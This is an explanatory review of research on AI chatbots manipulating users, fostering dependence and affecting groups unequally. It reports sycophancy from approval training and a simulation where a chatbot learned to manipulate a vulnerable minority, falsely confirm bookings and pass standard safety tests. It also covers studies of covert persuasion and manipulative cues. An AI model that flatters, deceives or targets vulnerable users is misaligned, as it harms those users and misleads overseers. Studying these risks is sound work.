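# Manipulation, dependence and unequal group effects of AI in social dialogue

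## The AI systems that take part in social dialogue and the three harms at issue

AI systems now take part in conversations that people used to have only with one another. They give advice about partners and relatives, keep people company, suggest the next words of a message and summarize group arguments. The chatbots among them run on large language models, programs that learn to continue a given text by training on vast amounts of writing. This use could cause three harms. A system may manipulate its users, make them dependent on it, or affect some groups worse than others.

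### Four kinds of system

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT answers questions on any subject, including personal ones. A woman might describe a quarrel with her sister and ask whether she should apologise. A companion is an AI product for an ongoing personal relationship. A user of Replika might tell the same character about his day every evening for a year. A writing assistant completes or rewords what someone is writing to another person, as when an email program offers a ready-made reply to a friend's invitation. An AI mediator summarises, rewords or steers a discussion between people. Residents who disagree about parking might give it their comments and then vote on the statement it drafts.

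Chatbots are the easiest of these systems to count. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the week before its May 2026 survey, up from 52% in early 2025. According to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), the Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Both surveys show use growing fast, and the gap between their figures probably comes from how the pollsters recruited people and worded the question.

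Companionship is harder to pin down, because most people who seek it from AI use general chatbots rather than companion products. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. A third had turned to AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had, 68% used general chatbots and only 5% used a dedicated companion product. Still, Replika, Character.AI, Snapchat's My AI and similar services have hundreds of millions of users between them. In the United States, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts the share of adult internet users who have significant emotional or social interactions with such bots at 27%. Yam (2026), in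 *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help.

Comparable figures for writing assistants and AI mediators are hard to find. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase in an email may not think of it as using AI, so a survey could easily miss it.

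### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason and decide. This distinction follows *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which defines a system's output as rationally persuasive when it is likely to change someone's mind through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Output is manipulative when it is likely to do so by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and also shame the client about his body.

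Philosophers disagree about what a manipulator does to the other person's reasoning. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits a chatbot that subtly frames every question so that one answer looks natural, but it fits guilt trips poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to overlook, yet people still call them manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of a subscription so tedious to cancel that customers give up, even though they know what the company is doing. He also objects on moral grounds that the hidden-influence view encourages authorities to train victims to spot manipulation when they should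 be restraining the manipulator.

In the survey by Rainie and Anderson, 22% of language-model users said they had felt manipulated. If manipulation is hidden, this figure would leave out the people it worked on best. It may also include some people who simply disliked the advice.

Robert Noggle focuses on the result the manipulator intends. In his 1996 account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet (a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation), and a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A guilt trip now counts as manipulation, since it produces more guilt than the situation deserves. Nagging is still hard to explain, because a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's 2025 version therefore treats manipulation as inducing mistakes, and counts giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement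 as a mistake. It remains open whether pressure works that way.

A definition that covers both bypassing and weakening reason includes subtle framing as well as open guilt trips, but its boundaries are vague. Graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview also work on more than reason, yet neither is obviously manipulation. A reader also cannot always tell from the words alone whether a message is manipulative. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. This matters for anyone who tests chatbots by looking for manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency, because a cue is evidence of manipulation but not proof.

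Manipulation differs from coercion and nudging, and it overlaps with deception. Coercion takes away any real choice, typically through a threat that nobody could be expected to resist, and the victim knows what is happening. Nudging changes the setting in which people choose but leaves every option open, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. Whether some nudges are also manipulative is disputed. One example is a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate but not the 10% death rate, which makes patients more likely to agree to the operation. Deception plants a false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, but manipulation doesn't require deception, since an AI companion could exploit a user's loneliness using only true statements.

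### Process harm and outcome harm

Process harm is damage to a person's reasoning, whatever they end up doing. Outcome harm occurs when the person ends up worse off. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot that has no information about a user's weight may give sound reasons for counting calories to someone who is already underweight. The persuasion is fair, but the user ends up worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reverse case, in which a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner wavers, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her going back. She is better off, but an honest way of helping her would still have been preferable.

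*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) holds that manipulation always involves process harm, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation. The philosopher Sarah Buss would disagree, since she argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice and that much of ordinary life, especially courtship, involves manipulation that people have no reason to reject. Her critics reply that false information and pressure reduce a person's control over her own ends, even when the final choice is hers. If Buss is right, a guilt-tripping message that has no bad effects is a minor concern, and researchers should focus on outcomes.

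In a study of 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues used propensity (how often a model uses manipulative cues) as a proxy for process harm and efficacy (how much a conversation changes what people believe or do) as a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is the weaker proxy, because a change in belief may result entirely from a good argument and may not harm the person. The law can set a stricter standard, as the EU's AI Act does by requiring actual or likely significant harm.

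### Whether a model can manipulate

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as both hidden and intentional. Noggle's 1996 account also implies intention, because it describes manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray. If these accounts are right, and if a language model has no intentions, then a chatbot does not manipulate anyone, even when its replies closely resemble a guilt trip. Only the people who build or use it could do so.

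Even for humans, requiring a conscious intent to manipulate seems too strict. Marcia Baron argues that wanting one's way and being reckless about how one gets it is enough for manipulation, even if the manipulator doesn't realise it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan never consciously intends this.

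Klenk proposes that manipulation is marked by indifference and requires no intention to mislead. Influence is indifferent in this sense when it aims at an effect and the choice of method is not explained by the aim of showing the other person reasons. For example, if a website owner lets software test several designs and automatically publish whichever sells most, the winning page may contain a trick that no human chose. Because a method can have a function that nobody intended, the account also covers automated systems. A button that offers the next video can count as manipulative if its function is to keep people watching.

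Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* explains why this account does not count everything that affects people as manipulation. A stranger's appearance may happen to give Daniel the urge to go drinking, but the stranger does not look that way because of its effect on Daniel. A feed that shows extremist videos is different because it shows them partly to get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to, even if its engineer never meant it to.

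A definition of manipulation can also require intent in a weaker sense. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, without implying that it has a mind or moral standing. This is difficult to show for a language model because its internal representation of the world is hard to inspect. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) avoids the difficulty by not requiring intent, on the practical ground that people want to notice manipulation whenever it occurs so that they can reduce it.

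That practical ground seems sufficient for assessing harm. If an AI companion's guilt trips keep a man from seeing his friends, the harm to him is the same whatever went on inside the model. Intent matters more for blame, though carelessness may be enough to hold a developer responsible.

The Cardiff argument depends on why a behaviour exists, and chatbots behave as they do partly because they are trained on human approval. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text. Then they have people rate or compare its answers, and adjust the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ratings typically cover brief, isolated exchanges, as Kirk and colleagues point out, although people go on to use the model for months. El-Sayed and colleagues note that such training can promote sycophancy, a model's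 tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### Dependence as wanting without liking

Dependence is continued or growing desire for an AI system that is out of proportion to the enjoyment or benefit it brings. Heavy use alone is not dependence, since someone who talks to a chatbot every day and benefits greatly from it may just be a keen user.

The idea comes from addiction research. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount how they came to separate wanting from liking. Their experiments on rats contradicted the dominant theory of the 1980s, that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces pleasure. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in key brain regions never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any reward, yet their faces showed normal enjoyment when they tasted a sweet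 solution. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more eagerly but did not like it any more. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting. According to their 1993 theory, repeated drug use makes this system oversensitive in vulnerable people, so craving grows even if enjoyment stays level or falls.

Kirk and colleagues applied the distinction between wanting and liking to chatbots. They treated sadness at the end of conversations as a sign of wanting, and ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was as a sign of liking. The two can rise or fall together. Liking can also rise without wanting, which they regard as healthy. They read wanting that rises while liking falls as a signal of dependence. The distinction applies only loosely here, because momentary sadness is mild compared with an addict's craving and the ratings don't measure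 dopamine.

"Dependent" also has an everyday sense that need not involve craving and is easy to confuse with this one. In the survey by Rainie and Anderson, 39% of users said that they were growing overly dependent on language models, meaning that they got answers from them without thinking for themselves.

### Unequal effects

An unequal effect is a difference between groups in how much an AI system helps or harms them. It can arise solely because one group uses the system more. Suppose 40% of young adults and 10% of pensioners use AI companions, and 5% of users in each group become dependent. Then 2% of all young adults and 0.5% of all pensioners become dependent, even though the risk to each user is the same.

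Groups may also differ in how strongly the same exposure affects them. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality and knowledge of the subject among the factors that affect how easily a person is persuaded. Someone prone to anxiety, for example, may be more easily swayed by fearmongering.

The system may also serve or represent some people worse than others. An AI mediator might leave a minority's objection out of its summary, and a writing assistant might keep steering some people towards phrases they wouldn't normally use. Language also matters for manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that an argument is no longer rational persuasion if the reader cannot follow its terms, so the same reply can be fair to one user and unfair to another.

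The remedies differ accordingly. An age limit reduces exposure, for instance, and does nothing for a minority whose views the summary leaves out.

### Trials, percentage points and odds ratios

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck and researchers can attribute a later difference in outcome to the condition. Kirk and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned each participant to one of several versions of a chatbot, which ranged from cold to strongly relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions invited a personal bond through behaviour such as simulated feelings and self-disclosure. Kirk and colleagues also compared people who talked to the chatbot for a month with people in a separate study who talked to it once. They did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so that comparison is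 weaker evidence of cause.

A percentage-point effect is the difference between two percentages. If 40% of one group and 44% of another take a chatbot's advice, the effect is 4 percentage points, although the relative increase is 10%. Kirk and colleagues also use percentage points for ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. On that scale, a rise of 4 points means that the average rating was higher, but it doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

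An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another, where an event with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). At the end of the month-long study, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot, so their odds were 0.44/0.56, or about 0.79. The odds ratio between this group and the people who had talked to the chatbot once was 2.02. Kirk and colleagues describe the first group as "twice as likely" to say goodbye, but strictly it had twice the odds. Dividing 0.79 by 2.02 gives odds of 0.39 for the other group, or a probability of about 28%, so the first group was roughly 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the event is rare.

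Odds ratios can also describe a gradual difference. In the same team's survey, the odds ratio for having sought companionship or support from AI was 0.98 per year of age, meaning each additional year multiplies the odds by 0.98. Over thirty years, this compounds to about 0.55, so a 50-year-old had just over half the odds of a 20-year-old.

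## Why training for approval could produce manipulation and dependence

Developers can produce a manipulative chatbot without intending to. They train models to give answers that people approve of immediately. People sometimes approve of flattery, and some give in to pressure. Harm that appears weeks later comes too late to affect their ratings, so training doesn't discourage it.

### From approval to flattery

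Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Developers usually fit a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score well on it. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before this training the chatbot agrees with probability *p*. Light training changes that probability by approximately

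β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If *p* is 30%, the reward gap is 0.5 and β is 0.2, agreement rises by about 2 percentage points. The approximation breaks down under heavy training. But if every agreeing answer earns exactly 0.5 more than every correction, the full formula gives 76% agreement at β = 4. So a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. A chatbot that almost never endorses the false belief to begin with changes much less, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero.

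In two experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers about personal conflicts 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

Large collections of training data show a weaker preference for agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human choices. In one dataset, paid workers picked the more helpful of two answers. They chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margins in the other two datasets were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of the preference came from cases where the user was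 right and agreement was appropriate.

This is evidence against the idea that people always reward flattery. However, the three datasets differ most on users' mistaken claims about morals or relationships, which matter for personal advice. For these claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study diverse values. Chatbot Arena is closer to ordinary use, so a company that trains on its own users' votes has more reason to worry about flattery than one that recruits its raters carefully.

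An experiment also supports the part of the argument about delay, although the delay was short. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained one shopping chatbot on simulated customers' immediate ratings and another on ratings those customers gave after learning how the purchase turned out. Then 200 people tried the chatbots. Right after the conversation, they rated the first 3.74 out of 5 and the second 3.69. Once they learned whether the product met their requirements, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. The first chatbot had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had the resolution the customer asked for.

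Dependence could arise in the same way. If users rate simulated feelings highly in a first conversation, training will produce more of them, even if they later make users want the chatbot more and enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues found that people approve of relationship-seeking behavior less in the long term than their short-term preferences suggest.

### When the target is time or subscriptions

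A company may care less about approval than about time spent, return visits or subscriptions kept. These targets can reward behaviour that users dislike. For example, a chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye may keep him talking even if it irritates him. These targets can also reward dependence more directly than approval does, because a count of daily users doesn't distinguish keen users from dependent ones.

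The best-documented case is that of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned daily or weekly as an important measure. Its engineers were then choosing among possible updates to GPT-4o, the default model. Users in a trial preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version too readily flattered users and prolonged conversations. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

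OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations looked good, but it had no specific test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, so the episode can't show how much the ratings alone contributed. It does show that choosing which version to release can introduce a preference for engagement, even if the training reward doesn't measure engagement.

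The incentive remained after the episode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, chief executive Sam Altman also wanted "better use of user signals". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes missed sales targets and continuing trouble keeping subscribers. OpenAI says people return because ChatGPT is useful. That is surely true of many, but we can't tell how many from the return rate alone.

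### The 2024 simulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the argument on simulated users. Their main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. The same model simulated most of the users' feedback. Some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, some were undecided about trying something harmful, and some asked political questions. Others wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see.

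The researchers trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, they collected new conversations, marked those with especially high or low ratings, and retrained the chatbot on them. They stopped when the ratings levelled off. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, falsely confirmed bookings, and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices users were considering. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

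In those runs every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is implausible for people who talk to a chatbot about their problems. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users in these therapy-like conversations reward good advice. The rest, the "gameable" users, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful wishes, and had background notes implying they were gullible or overdependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others properly. The result held when the notes did not describe these users as gullible.

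The researchers tried two fixes, but neither reliably prevented the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety-training examples into each round of training, which did little to reduce the harm even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They then used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, to remove harmful conversations before training. This filter often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped giving false confirmations but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

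The harmful models often scored no differently from the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. The added safety examples improved scores on these tests but did not make the therapy-like conversations much safer, so a developer who relied on the scores would have been falsely reassured.

### Why targeting a small minority pays

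A calculation with invented numbers shows why the manipulation is targeted and why the tests fail. Suppose all users give honest replies a reward of 0.6, but 2% give manipulative replies 0.9 and the other 98% give them 0.2. A chatbot then has three strategies.

| Strategy | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty to all | 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Manipulation of all | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2 | 0.214 |
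| Manipulation of the 2% alone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 | 0.606 |

Targeting scores best, but it raises the average reward by only 0.006. If the rewards are probabilities of a thumbs-up, a trial would need about 105,000 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Among the vulnerable users alone, about 30 ratings of each version would be enough. A company that detected the rise in the average would probably take it for an improvement.

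The calculation assumes that the chatbot can tell who is vulnerable. If it is unsure, manipulating a user yields a net gain on average only when the probability that he is vulnerable exceeds 4/7, or about 57%, because a wrong guess loses 0.4 and a right one gains 0.3. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a clue would have to be about 65 times as common among them as among other users to raise the probability that far. The simulation supplied such clues in the background notes. A real chatbot would have to find them in what people write or in stored information about them.

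When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. This was a general shift towards agreement, and the study did not test whether models single out vulnerable people. But it suggests that stored personal information can make a chatbot less likely to correct its user.

### Replies to the argument

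Williams and colleagues used simulated users rather than people, and they concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. In the conversations with undecided users, for example, anyone who chose the harmful action had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot well. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten exchanges was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The simulation therefore provides evidence about manipulation for immediate reward, but it did not test dependence.

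Evidence from real users supports part of the argument. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They compared the versions in a randomised trial, with at least a million prompts per version. The version trained most strongly for hearts earned 28% more of them, though hearts were rare to begin with, at about one reply in a thousand. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The same version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell.

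The changes in the chatbot's behaviour were fairly innocent. Its tone became more cheerful, and it said goodbye too often, because users in the training data tended to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on real users' approval therefore did reward superficial features at the expense of help, as the argument predicts. But it also pushed the chatbot towards ending conversations, the opposite of what a company maximising time spent would want. Han and colleagues do not report manipulation or the targeting of vulnerable users, and the simulation's most alarming result has not yet been shown among real people.

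Companies also lose by annoying their users. Complaints about the April 2025 update began at once, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Such complaints discourage behaviour that most users notice and dislike, which corresponds to the poor reward of 0.214 for manipulating everyone in the calculation above. They do much less to protect a vulnerable minority, whose members may be pleased with what they get. Complaints can also push companies towards more validation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI released a less validating model in August 2025, some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. The company later let customers choose a friendlier personality.

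Another reply is that developers can train on longer-term outcomes. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that this can work where the outcome is easy to check, such as whether a television has the right resolution. But it may never become clear whether a woman was right to stop speaking to her sister, and a simulation of how things turned out would be largely guesswork.

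Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require knowledge of later outcomes. It reduces the reward for agreeing with false beliefs just enough to stop training from increasing such agreement, and otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. But someone must first decide which beliefs are false, and as Cheng and colleagues point out, personal questions often have no agreed right answer.

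The choice of long-term outcome matters as well. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They suggest retention as a future training target, but warn that it is hard to predict from individual replies. Training for retention would penalise a chatbot for driving people away, but it would also reward one for making them dependent. To discourage dependence, a developer would have to measure whether coming back leaves people better off.

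## Experiments on persuasion and manipulation in one-to-one conversation

Training can teach a chatbot to manipulate simulated users, but the harm also depends on how real people respond, which researchers measure in randomised trials. Most large experiments concern politics, money or health, where a change of mind is easy to measure. Applying their results to advice about partners and friends takes some guesswork.

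### How far one open conversation moves people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and skilled people argue for the same policies. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten stances on UK policy, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

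Compared with a control conversation, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points, ordinary people recruited online by 4.7, and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours. In a later experiment, professional canvassers raised it by 6.9 points. Some of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

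The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false.

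The 13 points therefore probably reflect both fair and unfair influence, since some of the claims were false and others may have come too quickly to check.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate to charity. Participants could give any share of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

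These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

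In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot slips arguments into ordinary use, where people rarely ask it to argue with them for a quarter of an hour. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states, who spent four weeks getting familiar with it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

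One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. It was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the topic was relevant. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

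The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also estimated that, in a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error on the 1-point figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The 0.034 figure, which combines three questions, is better evidence of a small effect, but its margin of error also reaches zero. It is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned to test only for movement in the intended direction.

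The 21 points measure how many people would change their vote, so they are not directly comparable with the 13 points in the debating experiment, which are an average movement along a scale. Velez and colleagues also used a five-point scale, on which the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points, or about 12% of the scale's length. The two experiments therefore found roughly similar effects of open persuasion.

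Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. The covert arguments were also short, with about 54 words on basic income in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Among people who received at least one covert argument because of the instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's.

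The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation because participants answered questions about it immediately, while some had last encountered a covert argument weeks before. Among those whose chatbot had an opportunity to make one in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10. The effect of the open conversation would probably have faded too, as it did in the debating experiment, but the researchers dropped a planned follow-up survey after seeing how small the covert effect was.

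Even with this restrained version, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But they used it about as much as the others during the experiment and trusted it just as much.

These results are reassuring about companies that might want to nudge their users' politics in passing, but less so about social dialogue, where the user raises the subject. A man who talks to an AI companion about his marriage every evening gives it a chance to influence him on that subject each time. A smaller test by the same team suggests how much this matters. The team asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secretly been told to give some of them a rosy picture and the rest a balanced one. The rosy version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the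 effect of the covert arguments on basic income, and an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

### What manipulative cues add

Unlike the experiments above, nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues varied how manipulative the chatbot's tactics were. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro.

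In the policy studies, participants rated their support for a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

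About a third of the participants then turned over flip cards with short arguments favouring one option. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For half of them, Gemini was instructed to use manipulative cues. For the other half, it was given only the goal and told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Since the cards were also one-sided, the comparison shows what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading, which is a stricter test than comparing it with no persuasion.

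The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around them

Afterwards, participants stated their view again and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser, or putting some of their bonus into a campaign group, their chosen investment or a trial of the supplement. At the end, they learned that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious. The table gives the share who switched sides among participants who initially opposed the side the cards or chatbot favoured, and the share of all participants who committed money.

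| Outcome | Flip cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave bonus money to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini clearly beat the cards on most policy and finance outcomes, though not on donations to campaign groups. It had much less effect in health, where the goal-only version was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by other users. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects, possibly because of its safety training.

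Instructing Gemini to use manipulative cues changed its replies far more than it changed people's decisions. An LLM judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies in the policy conversations when the instructions asked for cues, and in 8.8% when they gave only a goal. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. People barely noticed the extra cues. On a five-point scale, they rated the version told to use cues 3.5 for balance and the other 3.7, and they found the two equally helpful.

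Across the three domains, the two versions differed significantly on 3 of 12 outcomes. The version told to use cues was better at strengthening a preference for a fund or a supplement, and at changing a preference for a supplement. It did at least as well on the other nine outcomes, so cues may have a small effect that the study could not detect. It is also unclear whether the cues caused the three differences, because the judge counted cues only in the policy conversations and only the goal-only version was told not to deceive.

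How often a chatbot uses manipulative cues (its propensity) is therefore a poor guide to how well it sways people (its efficacy). The goal-only version was nearly as effective on policy with less than a third as many replies containing such cues. A developer who halves the number of guilt trips in a chatbot's replies has reduced process harm, but may have done little to change how many people it sways.

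The cue counts are approximate. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but it matched ordinary raters on only 57% of harder cases. The counts also depend on the setting. When another language model played the participant, cues appeared in 64.5% of Gemini's replies with the manipulative instructions, 22.3% with the goal alone, and 1.9% with instructions to help the participant decide. Giving a chatbot a goal seems to bring out manipulative tactics even when it isn't told to use them.

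Some cues may backfire. People changed less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. But the cues were not assigned at random, so they may not have caused these differences. For example, a chatbot may appeal to fear because the person is already resisting. The researchers also tested many such links without adjusting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

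### Differences between India, the UK and the US

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. UK and US participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up bonus money, but less likely to become firmer in a view they already held. US participants were more likely than UK participants to become firmer in their policy views and to donate.

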